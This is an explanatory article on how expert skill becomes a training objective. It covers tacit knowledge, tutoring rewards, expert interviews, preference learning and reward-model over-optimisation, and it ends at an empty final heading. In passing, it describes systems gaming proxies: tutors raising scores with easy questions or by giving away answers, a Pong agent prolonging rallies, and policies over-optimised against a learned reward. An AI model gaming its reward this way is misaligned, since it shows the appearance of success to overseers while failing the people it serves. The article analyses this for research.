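# Turning human expertise into training objectives: answers, demonstrations, corrections and shared work

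## What does it mean to turn a skill into a training objective?

In machine learning, a training objective is the mathematical quantity that a learning algorithm is designed to increase or decrease. Engineers choose the quantity, and the algorithm improves it by adjusting the system's internal numbers, often billions of them. The system's abilities result from these adjustments. To teach a machine a human skill this way, someone has to find a quantity that tracks how well the machine does the job.

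Many skills are hard to turn into a training objective because experts rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they use but cannot fully state. An experienced teacher can tell from a pupil's pause that the pupil is lost, but may not be able to explain how. An engineer cannot write this knowledge directly into a formula and has to capture it indirectly, through what experts do, which options they prefer, what they correct and how their work turns out.

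### Knowing how to do something

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that "There are things that we know but cannot tell", now usually quoted in his later wording, "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even have a wrong theory of how she does it. The same is true of intellectual skills. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but Polanyi thought the lists were useless until the students had learnt to apply them at the bedside.

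Polanyi's explanation is that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on its parts without attending to them. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Polanyi accepted that other people can sometimes identify the parts, as motion studies do for some of the movements that make up a skill. But the performer had the skill before anyone described it, and a learner who has mastered every part must still discover the knack of combining them. Polanyi thought instruction works because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to bridge the gap between the teacher's words and the performance.

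The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, had reached a related conclusion by a different argument. He distinguished knowing a fact ("knowing that") from being able to do something ("knowing how"). Ryle imagined a good chess player who tells a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The poor player memorises them all but still plays badly, because he cannot see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about applying maxims would itself have to be applied, and so on without end. Ryle allowed that one can always, in principle, explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, but he argued that having the explanation is different from having the skill.

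Philosophers still dispute whether knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. Intellectualists think it is. On their view, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out an obvious objection. A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, "that is a way in which you could swim too". The beginner now knows the fact but still can't swim. Many intellectualists answer that he has to grasp the fact in a distinctively practical way, which their critics find obscure or circular. The dispute matters little for teaching machines, because neither side thinks that hearing the instructor's sentence is enough to teach the beginner to swim.

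The sociologist Harry Collins defends a more useful division here in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge could be told but is not, perhaps because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013), a review of Collins's book, describes it as knowledge located in society. Collins thinks that people could in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds, but that nobody can spell out the collective kind "as far as we can foresee". In practice the three usually occur together, and they feel alike to a learner. So when an expert fails to mention something, we cannot tell from the omission alone whether she could not say it or did not think to.

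### One mistake, three objectives

Suppose a pupil makes an arithmetic mistake and a tutor replies. Let $x$ be the situation, meaning the problem and the conversation so far, and let $t$ be a reply. A policy maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. For a machine tutor, the policy is a trained network, and $\pi_\theta(t \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to reply $t$ in situation $x$, where $\theta$ is the network's adjustable numbers. A loss is an objective that training reduces, usually a measure of error. A reward function scores states, actions or outcomes, and the learner is trained to increase the total score.

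One option is to match a human tutor. Collect $N$ situations $x_i$ together with the reply $t_i^*$ that the tutor gave in each, and minimise the loss

$$L_{\text{match}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(t_i^* \mid x_i).$$

If the network gives the tutor's reply a probability of 0.2, the loss on that example is 1.61. At a probability of 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. Any probability the network gives to another reply raises the loss, even if that reply is better than the tutor's.

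Another option is to score the reply itself. Let $r(x,t)$ be a reward function, for instance a mark against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. The network now produces its own replies, and training maximises their average mark:

$$J_{\text{reply}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,t)\big].$$

The recorded tutor has dropped out of the formula, and whatever human expertise remains is in $r$.

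Or one can score what the pupil later learns. Let $z$ be the pupil's mark on a test some weeks afterwards, taken without help, and maximise

$$J_{\text{learn}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[z \mid \text{the tutor follows } \pi_\theta\big].$$

This is an outcome score: it measures whether the teaching succeeded and leaves open how the tutor should have taught.

*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) comes close to comparing the three. The experiment used written mathematics lessons in which crowd workers played the tutors and a language model played the pupils. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked each reply against a rubric whose criteria included whether the reply identified the error, gave a useful hint and withheld the final answer. As a much more immediate stand-in for later learning, the experiment used a second model's estimate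 of the chance that the pupil's next answer would be correct.

In one of the lessons a trader buys strawberries at 50 dollars a dozen and sells them at 30 dollars a half dozen. The pupil announces a profit of 60 dollars on each dozen, having forgotten to subtract the cost. Three candidate replies received these scores:

| Reply | Is it the recorded tutor's reply? | Rubric mark (out of 10) | Estimated chance that the next answer is correct |
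|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that the strawberries cost money and tells the pupil to try again | Yes | 4 | 0.33 |
| Works out the profit on half a dozen and asks for the total (GPT-4o) | No | 10 | 0.59 |
| Asks only what half a dozen cost to buy (the model that Scarlatos and colleagues trained) | No | 10 | 0.84 |

The matching loss counts the curt human reply as correct and the two machine replies as errors. The rubric gives both machine replies the same score, above the human one, although one of them gives the pupil half the solution. The estimate of the next answer scores the machine reply that asks the smallest question higher than the other.

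The same pattern held over the whole test set. Human tutors averaged 6.97 on the rubric. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 7.20 with instructions alone, and training it to match the human tutors lowered its rubric score to 4.73. GPT-4o had the highest rubric score, 9.40, but its replies gave the pupil an estimated 0.49 chance of answering correctly next. When Scarlatos and colleagues trained the small model on an equal mixture of the two scores, its rubric score reached 9.37 and the pupil's estimated chance reached 0.65. Putting more weight on the pupil's next answer generally raised that chance and lowered the rubric score.

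These numbers show that the objectives diverge, but they are weaker evidence about which tutor teaches best. GPT-4o graded its own replies along with the others, and it had seen the criteria before writing its replies. When two university students ranked replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer, their rankings barely agreed (the rank correlation was 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). Scarlatos and colleagues stress that no real pupils took part. A pupil can also answer the next question correctly without learning anything. The winning reply in the strawberry lesson asks the pupil to divide 50 by 2, and a tutor could raise its score by asking questions that the pupil can already answer. Most of the trained model's questions demanded more than that, but the estimate does not require them to.

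Measuring $z$ directly would settle the matter, but researchers seldom do it. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) coded 88 studies of tutoring by language models. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, 10 measured whether people learnt anything, and one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Direct measurement is rare partly because a test mark arrives long after the lesson and gives little indication of which of the tutor's replies helped. A score on every reply is far easier to train on, but a system can raise that score without teaching better. In one simulated experiment that the paper describes, tutors gave away more of the solution when they were rewarded more heavily for pupils' immediate success on the problem.

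### What questions and answers leave out

Both the matching loss and the rubric need information from people, and the simplest way to get it is to ask. Answer querying is interaction limited to self-contained questions and answers. A machine can query an expert, as when a tutor labels an error, grades a reply or says which of two replies is better, or a user can query a machine, as when a pupil types a question to a chatbot. Either way, the question must contain everything the answerer will know about the case, and the exchange ends with the answer.

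Much of what a tutor does never takes that form. A tutor watching a pupil struggle has to decide whether to speak now or wait another minute. Asking her "what would you reply here?" removes that decision, because the question assumes she will speak. Adak and colleagues note that designers of recent systems have begun to treat timing as part of the policy, for example by having the tutor anticipate a pupil's question.

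A written question also loses context. The tutor may know that this pupil gives up when told he is wrong, but little of that appears in the question. Polanyi gives an example of how much an isolated query can leave out. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold. He already had the knowledge to identify Gold, but he recognised him only when they showed him a film of Gold walking about.

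Separate answers also don't show how the work develops. What a tutor says in the tenth minute may depend on a plan she formed in the first, and a grader who sees only the tenth minute cannot judge that plan. The mistakes an expert prevents are the hardest to ask about. When a tutor picks an example to head off a common confusion, the student doesn't make the error, so no one thinks to ask about it.

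Experts can teach machines through several channels that carry more of this:

- Demonstration: the machine learns from a record of the expert doing the task, such as the transcript of a whole lesson.
- Correction: the expert changes what the machine is doing or has just produced, for instance by stopping a hint that gives too much away.
- Editing: the expert rewrites the machine's draft, and the changes become material for training.
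- Shared work: the expert and the machine do the job together, each adjusting to the other as it proceeds.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about whether machines can acquire human expertise tend to confuse three questions: whether the skill can be stated, whether a machine can learn it from examples, and whether anyone can score how well its goal has been met. The answers vary independently, so answering one question does not answer the others.

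People are very bad at explaining how they recognise faces. The British police of Polanyi's day kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the picture served as only one clue among others. Programmers who tried to write down rules for perception ran into the same difficulty. A viewpoint article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM recounts how machines did learn to recognise faces once labelled pictures became plentiful. The task was also easy to score, since the name attached to a face is either right or wrong. Tacit knowledge turned out to be much less of an obstacle to learning the skill from examples than to programming it by hand.

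The same article warns against the opposite error of making a machine relearn from data what people could simply tell it. Its example is a system that learnt to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are short and well known. A new employee who refused to hear the company's procedures and worked them out by observation instead would be similarly inefficient. The warning applies particularly to Collins's relational tacit knowledge, which an expert has left unsaid for no deep reason. The easiest remedy in that case is to ask a better question, and collecting many examples may be a waste of effort. A better question would not have helped Ryle's chess player, who had been told everything and still could not play.

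For tutoring, each question has a partial answer. A rubric states some of what good tutors do. Adak and colleagues judge that training on tutors' transcripts teaches the form of tutoring but not how to weigh one educational aim against another. A later test can measure whether tutoring met its goal, but this measure is slow and noisy, and few researchers have used it.

Tacit knowledge is easiest to overlook in the question about scoring. A machine can learn from examples or rewards without anyone stating how experts do the job, but whoever writes a reward function must state what counts as doing it well, and that standard may itself be tacit. Collins gives the example of a martial artist who could win a bout by hitting his opponent over the head with a baseball bat. Everyone in the sport knows that this would not be a right move, and that knowledge belongs to the community of fighters. A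 reward function that recorded only who won would score the bat attack as highly as a legitimate win.

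## Can experts say what they know?

The most direct way to give a machine a skill is to ask an expert how she does the job and write down the answer. In the 1970s and 1980s this was the usual way to build an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to the facts of a case to reach a conclusion. A knowledge engineer interviewed the specialist, turned her answers into rules, ran them on test cases and went back with more questions when the rules failed.

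MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to help doctors identify bacterial infections, held several hundred such rules. According to one, roughly, if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (0.6, where 1 is certainty) that it is *Bacteroides*. A doctor can read this rule and disagree with it, but to supply it she has to know which features matter, name them, and put a number on how much they count.

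Expert systems succeeded at a fair number of narrow tasks, but they were slow to build. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who led much of the early work, blamed the difficulty of getting knowledge out of specialists and into the program. This problem became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

Webb (1996), in *Integrating machine learning with knowledge acquisition through direct interaction with domain experts*, described a program that let specialists write and edit simple if-then rules without a knowledge engineer. In informal trials, doctors and financial analysts did this without difficulty, but Webb thought experts were poor at describing their expertise completely enough for a computer to run it, and that they communicated it better through cases. A doctor who cannot say what is wrong with a rule may still recognise a patient it should not apply to, and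 a learning algorithm can then narrow the rule to exclude that patient. Someone still has to decide which features of a case to record, because an algorithm cannot find a rule about a pupil's hesitation, for example, if the data do not include hesitation.

Tom Gruber also relied on cases in his doctoral thesis, which he published as a book in 1989. His program followed an expert through a task and asked her to justify her decisions. *Knowledge Acquisition*, an account on Gruber's website, describes an experiment in which a cardiac surgeon explained how to treat a patient with signs of heart disease. The program already contained enough about diagnosis to present the case, but it lacked strategy, such as the order of tests and interventions that keeps the risk lowest. Gruber wanted the program to store each choice with its reason, so that it could give the reason when it later recommended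 the same choice. The program could record what the surgeon decided, but it had only the surgeon's own account of why, and by 1989 psychologists had given grounds for doubting such accounts.

### Why people misreport their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they did something, people work out what would plausibly cause a person to do it and report that.

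In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, passers-by judged the quality of articles of clothing set out in a row. They chose the right-most article far more often than the others. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In the best-known version, the articles were identical pairs of stockings, so differences in quality could not explain the choice. Nisbett and Wilson also cite an experiment in which people wrote essays against their own opinions and moved towards the view they had argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

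People asked how they remembered their mother's maiden name tend to say that it just came to them, but they answer fluently when asked why they like someone. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people have ready-made theories about liking and none about memory, so a fluent answer doesn't show that they have better access to their own mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to be accurate when the real influence was both noticeable and plausible. If they are right, a tutor who says she simplified a problem because the pupil was lost is probably correct, since anyone would expect that to be the reason. She is less likely to report the cues that a knowledge engineer most needs to hear about, which are the ones no theory of teaching mentions.

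It is unclear how far this applies to experts. Early critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people cannot report, and a reanalysis of one of Nisbett's experiments found evidence that participants had some access to these processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to report. Shoppers choosing stockings also have much less practice at their task than surgeons or teachers have at theirs.

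The reply that matters most for teaching machines came from the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who argued that the reliability of a report depends on how one asks for it. A person can say aloud what she is attending to without disturbing the work much, as people do when they mutter through long division. She is more prone to error when she explains her reasons, which takes inference, or recalls them afterwards, which takes memory. Many of the results that Nisbett and Wilson relied on came from asking people about causes after the event. Ericsson and Simon would have the expert think aloud while she works and leave the explaining to the researcher.

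That justifies only some self-reports. Thinking aloud can capture what a person pays attention to, but with practice people gradually need to pay less attention. A surgeon who no longer notices that she is making a decision will not mention it, however carefully an interviewer asks her to think aloud.

### What surgeons leave out

Researchers have measured what experts leave out in surgery, where they can compare an expert's account with a list of what the procedure requires. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three colorectal surgeons performing a colonoscopy in front of junior doctors. They told the surgeons to think out loud and describe every step and decision thoroughly. The surgeons described 43%, 25% and 38% of the decision points, which included judging how hard to push the scope without causing harm. They mentioned about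 half of the practical steps but explained how to perform fewer of them. Their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. Because the surgeons were also explaining the procedure to an audience, this was a looser test of thinking aloud than Ericsson and Simon had in mind.

Training specialists often say that experts leave out about 70% of the decisions when they describe a complex task, a figure given in Yates, Feldon and Clark's *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*. A study often cited for it is Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, in which ten trauma surgeons described how to insert a temporary shunt into the femoral artery in an emergency. Four spoke from memory, five had visual aids and instruments to hand, and one went through a structured interview. The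 surgeons who were not interviewed left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. The figure therefore comes from a few surgeons describing one operation, and the comparison with structured interviewing depends on a single interviewee.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations of experts* (2014), another small study, reports a similar figure. Three surgeons taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening through the neck into the airway, and three others supplied the reference list of steps. The teachers omitted 51% of the actions and an average of 73% of the decision steps, though the list had only five decision steps. It seems safe to say that experts explaining a procedure omit a large share of the decisions in it. The 70% figure was not measured in tutoring or engineering, so it can't be assumed to hold there.

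The structured interview in these studies is cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for drawing out the judgements behind skilled work. *Developing cognitive task analysis and the importance of socio-cognitive competence/insight* (Gore, Banks and McDowall, 2018) describes a version meant for people without a background in psychology. The interviewer first spends up to half an hour having the expert divide the task into three to six steps and pick the one that needs the most thought. The interviewer then spends up to two hours on that step, asking about particular incidents, such as a time when the expert noticed something that others had missed, or when her judgement conflicted with what the equipment indicated. The results go into a table of the difficult decisions, the cues for each, and the mistakes a novice would make. Militello (2026), who helped to develop the method, describes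 its use in training staff to recognise sepsis.

Prompting of this kind recovers a good deal of what experts leave out. In the cricothyrotomy study, the surgeons described 44% of the steps when they spoke freely and 66% once the interviewer had questioned them. Sullivan and colleagues compiled their colonoscopy checklist from interviews with the same three surgeons who had left so much out, so the surgeons must have been able to describe at least some of what they omitted. Many of the omissions were closer to what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could tell but don't. But because the checklist came only from these surgeons, it would have missed any decision that none of them could put into words, and the study may therefore undercount what they left out.

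Sullivan and colleagues report that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of expertise through these interviews. The results also depend on who takes part. Gore and colleagues trained engineers at a petroleum additives company to interview one another, and one group got little information because an interviewee who saw himself as senior gave curt, condescending answers. When the interviews go well, they seem to produce good teaching material. Gore and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which training based on cognitive task analysis had a large effect (0.87 standard deviations), though the meta-analysis drew on few studies.

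### Inferring the steps from what experts do

Instead of interviewing experts, researchers can give a language model records of experts at work and have it write out the steps the experts seem to follow. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this in mathematics tutoring and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

Their data and their benchmark both came from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, who had applied cognitive task analysis to tutoring. Wang and colleagues took 700 excerpts from online lessons with pupils aged roughly six to eleven, each ending in a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. They worked with four experienced teachers. Two of them rewrote novices' replies and met one of the researchers weekly to discuss what they had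 noticed, how they wanted to react and why. Out of these meetings came a framework of three decisions, which the other two teachers then checked:

1. Infer the type of error, for example a guess, a careless slip or a misread question.
2. Choose a strategy, such as giving a hint, simplifying the question or encouraging the pupil.
3. Identify the intention behind the strategy, such as diagnosing the mistake or motivating the pupil.

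Each decision is a choice from a menu of options, and Wang and colleagues found that these choices mattered a great deal. Human raters' average preference score for GPT-4's replies rose from 0.54 to 0.95 when the model was given the decisions an expert had made for that pupil, and fell to 0.32 when it was given decisions picked at random. GPT-4 scored 1.02 when it made the three decisions itself, and the experts' own replies scored 1.26.

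Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a later model, 320 of these conversations. Each contained the lesson topic, the exchange up to the mistake, the novice's reply and an expert's reply. They asked the model to extract the experts' thinking as a series of decisions. A typical list had eight steps:

1. Identify the mistake.
2. Acknowledge the pupil's effort.
3. Clarify the concept.
4. Ask probing questions.
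5. Give a corrective example.
6. Encourage another attempt.
7. Check for understanding.
8. End with positive reinforcement.

For comparison, they had GPT-4o write one list without seeing any conversations and another based on the conversations but limited to three steps to match the experts' framework.

In the first study, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to write replies to 122 mistakes that had not been used to make the lists. GPT-4o then rated the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and Cho and colleagues averaged the three scores. In the second study, people who had never tutored mathematics read three worked examples and either one kind of guidance or none. Each person then wrote replies to five mistakes. Cho and colleagues recruited 100 people per group and kept between 85 and 99 after excluding those who had ignored the instructions or failed an attention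 check. They measured the gap between the expert's score and the novice's on the same mistake, using only the ratings for usefulness and caring.

| Guidance | Machine replies: gain over no guidance | Number of novices | Novices: points behind the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99 | 0.843 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without conversations | 0.432 | 85 | 0.482 |
| Experts' three-step framework | 0.470 | 87 | 0.429 |
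| Three steps inferred from conversations | 0.623 | 94 | 0.463 |
| Steps inferred from conversations, no limit on number | 0.716 | 91 | −0.088 |

The unrestricted list inferred from conversations beat the experts' framework by 0.246 points for machine replies and by 0.517 points for novices, and both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Novices who read the unrestricted list scored about the same as the experts on average, but the range of uncertainty runs from 0.78 points ahead to 0.61 behind, so they could really be better or worse than the experts. In a simple regression, the kind of guidance explained about 1% of the variation in the gap, so differences between people and between mistakes mattered far more. The list that GPT-4o wrote without any conversations did about as well as the experts' framework in both studies.

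### What the ratings rewarded

Nearly all of the scores came from GPT-4o, which had also written the lists and, in the first study, the replies. Cho and colleagues checked its scores against those of eight people with tutoring experience, who rated 40 replies between them. The two sets of rankings agreed fairly well overall (a correlation of 0.71), and better on caring (0.79) than on usefulness (0.54). The ranking of the two main kinds of guidance also held when xAI's Grok did the scoring, and when two recent Claude models carried out all of the first study. The ranking reversed with an older, weaker Claude model, which did better with the experts' framework.

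These checks make it unlikely that the result is peculiar to one model's scoring, but they don't show that human judges would find the same advantage. The 40 replies were spread over all the conditions, too few to compare any two. Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o scored the replies guided by the inferred list 0.675 points above those written by experts, whereas human judges in Wang and colleagues' study rated the experts above every machine condition. The models and criteria also differed, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but the change of judge may explain some of the reversal.

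The inferred list beat the experts' framework mostly on caring. Among novices, it narrowed the gap in caring by 0.818 points more than the framework did, while the difference in usefulness was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Machine replies gained 0.448 points in caring and 0.170 in usefulness, though the gain in usefulness is doubtful. Cho and colleagues attribute this pattern to the wording. The inferred list has the tutor begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, which anyone can do at once, whereas the framework includes encouragement as one of about ten options. Around 60% of the novices' replies in the inferred-list group opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". Kindness to a struggling child is part of teaching, but a stock opening phrase is a small part of what an expert knows, and experts could easily have mentioned it if asked.

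Cho and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a college's generic tips on correcting students in any subject. Its replies scored about as high overall as those based on the inferred list, but they were more caring and less useful. The difference in usefulness is the best evidence that the conversations contributed something specific to mathematics teaching. When the model could search all 420 training conversations, its list also scored higher overall than the generic tips. Lists inferred from only one to three conversations produced worse and less stable replies than lists inferred from many. These results show that the transcripts supplied information, but not that the lists explain experts better than experts explain themselves.

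The comparison also needs a fair expert-written baseline. Cho and colleagues call the three-step framework the experts' "best effort", but it came from one set of meetings with a few teachers. Wang and colleagues designed it to describe and label decisions, so it reads as a classification with terse menus, while the inferred list reads as instructions to a beginner. GPT-4o and the novices also received the framework without the case-by-case choices that had helped GPT-4 in the earlier study. In a stronger test, experts would write instructions for novices and revise them after seeing novices use them, and researchers would then compare the revised version with the model's.

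### Steps that help and steps that experts use

Suppose the inferred list had won on every measure. It could still be wrong about how experts think. Let $h$ be a conversation ending in a mistake, $r$ the expert's reply, and $d$ her unspoken decisions about the error, the strategy and the intention. Wang and colleagues treat the reply as depending on both $h$ and $d$, so the chance of seeing a given reply is

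$$p(r \mid h) = \sum_{d} p(r \mid h, d)\, p(d \mid h).$$

Transcripts are evidence about the left-hand side of the equation. Many combinations of terms on the right-hand side add up to the same total, and each is a different account of the expert's thinking.

In one of the conversations, a pupil is asked how many cookies Mike has left if he starts with four and eats three. The pupil answers ten. The expert praises the attempt and suggests drawing four cookies and rubbing out three. One tutor might judge that the pupil is guessing in 80% of cases like this, and draw a picture whenever she thinks so. Another might make no diagnosis and draw pictures in 80% of her subtraction lessons. Their replies would look the same in cases like this one. But when a pupil who understands subtraction makes a slip, the first tutor would not draw a picture, while the second usually still would. A more varied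 set of transcripts could therefore tell them apart, provided the written words reveal which pupils were guessing. If the first tutor relies on a pause or a tone of voice, no number of transcripts would be enough to distinguish them.

Part of the eight-step list seems to have come from outside the conversations. The list includes checking what the pupil understood afterwards and bringing the exchange to a close, but the conversations stop at the expert's first reply, and the prompt asked only for decisions made before it. Both steps are standard teaching advice, which GPT-4o had presumably absorbed in training. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain themselves in a similar way, by giving reasons that would plausibly produce their behaviour. Language models are very good at producing plausible reasons, some of which will be right.

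For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether a list matches how experts think, as long as it helps a novice write better replies or works as a rubric for grading a machine's replies. It does matter when someone relies on the list in situations the transcripts did not cover, because two accounts that fit the same transcripts can lead to different recommendations there. Ratings of the finished replies cannot show which account is right. To find out, researchers would have to use the list to predict what experts will do with new pupils, change one feature of the case at a time, and see whether the experts change their approach as predicted from the list.

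## What can a machine learn from experts' answers, choices and grades?

An expert who cannot explain how she works can still do the job when given a case, and she can usually tell good work from bad. Engineers use both abilities by asking experts to write example answers, choose the better of two outputs, or grade an output against written criteria. Each time, the expert answers a self-contained question. But a page of her own prose gives a learning algorithm far more information than a choice between two drafts, and grading requires her to state what she is looking for.

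### Model answers

A company that wants a medical chatbot can ask doctors to write good replies to patients' questions and then train a network to predict those replies. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. If a doctor's answer to question $x$ consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_K$, the log-likelihood loss is

$$L_{\text{answer}}(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}).$$

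This is the matching loss from the tutoring example, written out so that the network predicts each token from the ones before it.

The loss weights all tokens equally. If the doctor writes "give 150 units", the loss penalizes a low probability for "150" as much as the same probability for "give". The doctor knows that a wrong number could kill someone, but the loss doesn't account for this.

Even so, training often starts with example answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) began their experiments with GPT-3 models that they had trained on answers written by people.

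### Choices between two outputs

Many people can recognise good work that they could not produce. They also find it easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on either. The standard model of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a reward $r$, and that the expert prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

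The Elo ratings of chess players work in a similar way, with the gap between two ratings predicting how often the stronger player wins. At a gap of 0 the odds are even. At a gap of 1 the better answer wins 73% of the time, and at a gap of 3 it wins 95% of the time. Adding ten points to every answer's reward changes none of these predictions. (The model is one case of a more general account of choice that also covers demonstrations and corrections.)

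Nobody knows the rewards in advance, so engineers train a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, to estimate them. For each pair in which the expert preferred $a$ to $b$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{choice}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(a) - r_\phi(b)\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model already scores $a$ one point above $b$, and 1.31 if it scores $b$ one point above $a$. In the second case, training shifts the two scores further in $a$'s favour.

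The reward model can then stand in for the expert. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Engineers usually add a penalty that stops the policy from drifting too far from the model it started as, $\pi_0$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0\big).$$

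Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' answers differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues were the first to make this work with large neural networks on complex tasks. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. Each choice took three to five seconds. With 700 choices, robots learnt eight standard tasks nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' true rewards. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips by making 900 choices themselves in under an hour. They could recognise a good backflip, although it is unclear how anyone would write a formula for one, and a person could hardly demonstrate one in a one-legged body.

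The method worked less well when Christiano and colleagues collected all the choices at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learnt to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had learnt only part of the game from the early clips. They concluded that people need to keep comparing clips as the agent's behaviour changes.

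### How little one choice carries

A choice between two drafts has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. Twenty drafts can be ranked in $20!$ different orders, or about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. In the worst case, each choice rules out no more than half of the orders still possible. Since $\log_2(20!)$ is about 61.1, even an expert who never makes a mistake may need 62 or more comparisons to rank all twenty.

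Real choices carry less than a bit. Suppose the learner knows that two drafts are one point apart but has no idea which is better. The expert will pick the better one 73% of the time, and the information in her choice is

$$1 + 0.73 \log_2 0.73 + 0.27 \log_2 0.27 \approx 0.16 \text{ bits}.$$

A model answer carries much more information. If a network gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of one in four, the answer contains 400 bits that the network did not already have. Many of those bits concern wording that the expert would happily change, so this count overstates the difference, though it is still large.

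The expert's choice also does not show why she made it. Say a doctor prefers a draft that is shorter, gives the correct dose and has a kinder tone. Any of these could explain her choice, and a reward model that had learnt only to favour short drafts would predict it correctly. More choices can separate these explanations, as long as length, accuracy and tone do not vary together across the drafts compared. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that, in practice, reward models trained on comparisons tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. They also need many comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that their reward models for text predicted choices little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000.

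### Optimising the learned reward too far

A reward model is a measurable proxy for what the expert wants. Training a policy against it improves the work at first but can later make it worse, which is known as over-optimisation. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect using a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

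One way they did this was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy (this $\beta$ is not the penalty above). The curve rises, peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, and at twice that distance has lost everything it gained. For reinforcement learning the curve was $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which also rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ curve to data with $n$ up to 1,000 and then found that it predicted the results up to 60,000.

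Error in the proxy explains part of this. When a policy picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, it tends to pick one that the proxy has overrated. If the errors are random and vary as much as true quality does, only half of the apparent improvement is real. Under simple assumptions about the errors, this would shrink the improvement but never make the gold score fall, so the fall must have some further cause. The Pong example suggests that optimisation takes the policy to kinds of behaviour that nobody compared, where the proxy's scores mean little.

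Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. The KL penalty helped less than one might expect, since in these experiments it acted much like stopping training early. How far a model can safely be optimized against the proxy must depend on how many comparisons trained the proxy. The original curves do not establish that relationship, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) aims to derive.

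### From choices to written criteria

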